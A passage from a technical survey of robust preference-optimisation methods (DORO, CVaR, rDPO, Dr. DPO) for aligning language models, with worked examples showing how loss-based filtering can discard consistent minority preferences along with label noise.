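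4. Take a gradient step on the model with that threshold.

With the five losses from the first section (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0), setting $\epsilon=0.2$ discards the 2.0. CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ on the remaining four is the average of 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.35. Without the discard, the two highest losses average 1.2. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this kind of filtering as an "optimistic" layer on top of DRO.

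The table shows accuracy on the worst labelled group. CivilComments is a set of online comments, some of them toxic.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on plain DRO in all six comparisons, though several gains were within the margin of error. On CelebA, it also raised the average accuracy of CVaR from 82.8% to 92.9%. But Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they instead chose the CelebA model by validation CVaR, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 39.8% for CVaR with DORO and 44.8% for average-loss training.

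DORO discards a minority if it has the highest losses and its share is at most $\epsilon$. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or about 3.4 in each batch of 400. At $\epsilon=0.01$, DORO discards four photographs per batch, enough to remove all the blond men from a typical batch. In one test, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\epsilon=0.005$ and fell at larger values. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, but accuracy would follow the same pattern if larger values of $\epsilon$ had begun to remove the minority. The trimming method for survival losses described earlier carries the same risk.

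In preference data, DORO may even discard the minority and keep the mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comparisons come from a minority with firm preferences and have a loss of 2.3. Another 50 are labelling mistakes on close calls, where the model gave the recorded loser a 0.6 chance of winning, so their loss is 0.92. The other 900 have a loss of 0.2. At $\epsilon=0.05$, DORO discards every minority comparison. All 50 mistakes then fall in the worst tenth of the remaining comparisons and get 53% of the weight.

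Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most three times DORO's objective or $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, whichever is larger, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared loss and $\epsilon$ is the share of bad data. But a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. The theorem can only improve on this limit if $\epsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$, which is about 1% for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

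*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. This can happen in high-dimensional data. If each of 100 features has a standard deviation of 1, ordinary points lie about 10 units from the centre. Outliers 10 units away in one shared direction have about the same loss as ordinary points, because the loss here is the squared distance, so sorting by loss doesn't find them. If they make up 10% of the data, they still move the mean by one unit.

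### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the average loss without trying to find the wrong labels. Their method, rDPO, assumes that every label has the same known probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on the recorded label and $\ell'$ is the loss on the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell-\epsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

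Suppose a comparison has a loss of 0.2 with the right label and therefore 1.71 with the wrong one. If 10% of labels are wrong, the ordinary loss averages 0.35. The corrected loss is 0.01 with the right label and 1.90 with the wrong one. It averages 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

The correction makes training data less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times at an error rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. The corrected loss also has no lower bound. At $\epsilon=0.1$, it is −1.25 for a margin of 10 and keeps falling as the margin grows. A network that can fit every recorded label can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of those labels, including the wrong ones.

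In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward on these noisy labels was 0.99 for rDPO and 0.88 for DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. The reversals were random and their rate, $\epsilon$, was known, as the theory assumes. In practice, developers would have to tune $\epsilon$.

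A consistent minority violates the assumption that dissenting labels are random errors. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer response A and the assumed error rate is $\epsilon$, the corrected loss trains the model as though the share were $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. With $q=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 1. A developer who mistook a dissenting tenth of annotators for a 10% error rate would therefore train the model as though nobody preferred B.

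### Dr. DPO reverses the worst case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a method called Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". They say that it optimises against worst-case scenarios, but the sign of the objective makes it do the opposite. The inner problem maximises the average of $h=\log\sigma(m)$ over distributions near the training data. Since $h$ is minus the DPO loss, this finds the distribution with the lowest loss, whereas DRO looks for the one with the highest. The resulting training loss is

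$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

which weights comparison $i$ in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The KL DPO of Xu and colleagues uses $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ instead.

The table shows how each method treats two comparisons with losses of 0.2 and 2.0 when $\beta'$ and $\tau$ are both 1. The last column combines the weights with the slope of the loss.

| Method | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weight on loss 2.0 | Share of the total pull from loss 2.0 |
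|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case KL | 14% | 86% | 97% |
| DPO | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| rDPO, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| Dr. DPO | 86% | 14% | 44% |

Wu and colleagues give a similar example, with $\beta'=0.1$ and losses of 0.1 and 1.0. Nearly all the weight goes to the loss of 0.1, and they call this weighting a worst-case distribution. The weighted loss is about 0.1, well below the ordinary average of 0.55. Dr. DPO's objective never exceeds the ordinary average loss, so it cannot be an upper bound on the loss of a badly served subgroup.

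Lowering the weight of high-loss comparisons is a sensible response to random errors. Wu and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data with up to 40% of the labels reversed, and measured how often it preferred the right response in test comparisons. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO, from 64.4% to 57.1% for rDPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO. However, the share of Dr. DPO's responses that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own rose from 56.7% to 61.7% with the same reversals, which makes that measure hard to interpret.

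Wu and colleagues take the gain without reversals as a sign that the original labels contain errors. A consistent minority could also explain the gain. Accuracy is highest when the model always predicts the majority's choice, so giving dissenters less weight can raise accuracy even if none of them made a mistake. Jian and Yang classify rDPO and Dr. DPO as robust methods for preference-level shift, which covers both noisy feedback and differing preferences.

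### Two populations with the same losses

Suppose annotators choose between detailed responses (A) and short ones (B), and 90% of the recorded votes are for A. Either everyone prefers A but records the wrong choice 10% of the time, or nobody makes mistakes and 10% of people always prefer B. If each comparison has one vote and nothing identifies the voter, the datasets from these two populations look the same, so any model has the same distribution of losses on both.

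A method that relies on those losses must therefore treat the two populations alike. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ gives A and B equal scores in both, which is a reasonable compromise for the second population but a mistake for the first. If the model favours A, DORO at $\epsilon=0.1$ discards every vote for B in both populations. Zhai and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no method can avoid this problem. They construct training data that could be entirely clean or contain a fraction $\epsilon$ of outliers, and the best model differs between the two cases.

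More information about the votes can separate the populations:

| Evidence | 10% random errors | 10% consistent minority |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for B, with one vote per comparison | 10% | 10% |
| Two different people agree | 82% | 82% |
| The same person agrees with their earlier vote | 82% | 100% |
| People who choose B in at least five of ten related comparisons | 0.2% | 10% |
| Votes for B within a recorded group that contains only the minority | 10% | 100% |

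Collecting votes from more people is not enough, because it measures the amount of disagreement but not its source. Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO, which relies on such vote shares, therefore treats a hard minority and mislabelled data alike. Reward models that predict a spread of scores have a similar limitation, because a wide spread can result from either errors or differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that their models of this kind recognised divided pairs better than standard reward models did, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains similar models on four datasets with repeated annotation.

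If one person's errors on repeated votes are independent, the rate at which people agree with themselves minus the rate at which they agree with others is exactly $2\operatorname{Var}(p)$, where $p$ is each person's probability of choosing A. This difference is zero for the first population and 0.18 for the second. A developer could estimate it by asking some annotators to repeat comparisons and giving the same comparisons to other people. With 200 repeats by the same person and 200 by someone else, the standard error would be at most about 0.05 if the comparisons were independent. The estimate would be too high if people remembered their earlier answers.

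Few datasets contain the information needed to tell the two apart. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse annotators who each rate different responses, so nobody can measure disagreement on the same pair. According to *Whose Gold?*, PRISM has this problem because each conversation had only one participant, while HelpSteer2 came with averaged scores and no annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual HelpSteer2 judgements, including pairs that the original dataset had left out because annotators disagreed strongly.

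Filtering can also remove a minority before training begins. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward-model dataset annotated by a small group of PhD students, dropped 15% of samples because the annotators could not agree on a preferred response. This removes consistent minority preferences along with random errors, and reweighting cannot recover the dropped comparisons.

Even consistent choices are not always preferences a model should follow. An annotator who misreads the rating scale will choose the wrong response every time, and a group of crowdworkers may all miss the same factual error. Asking people to explain a sample of their choices would expose a misread scale, but finding factual errors requires checking the responses themselves.
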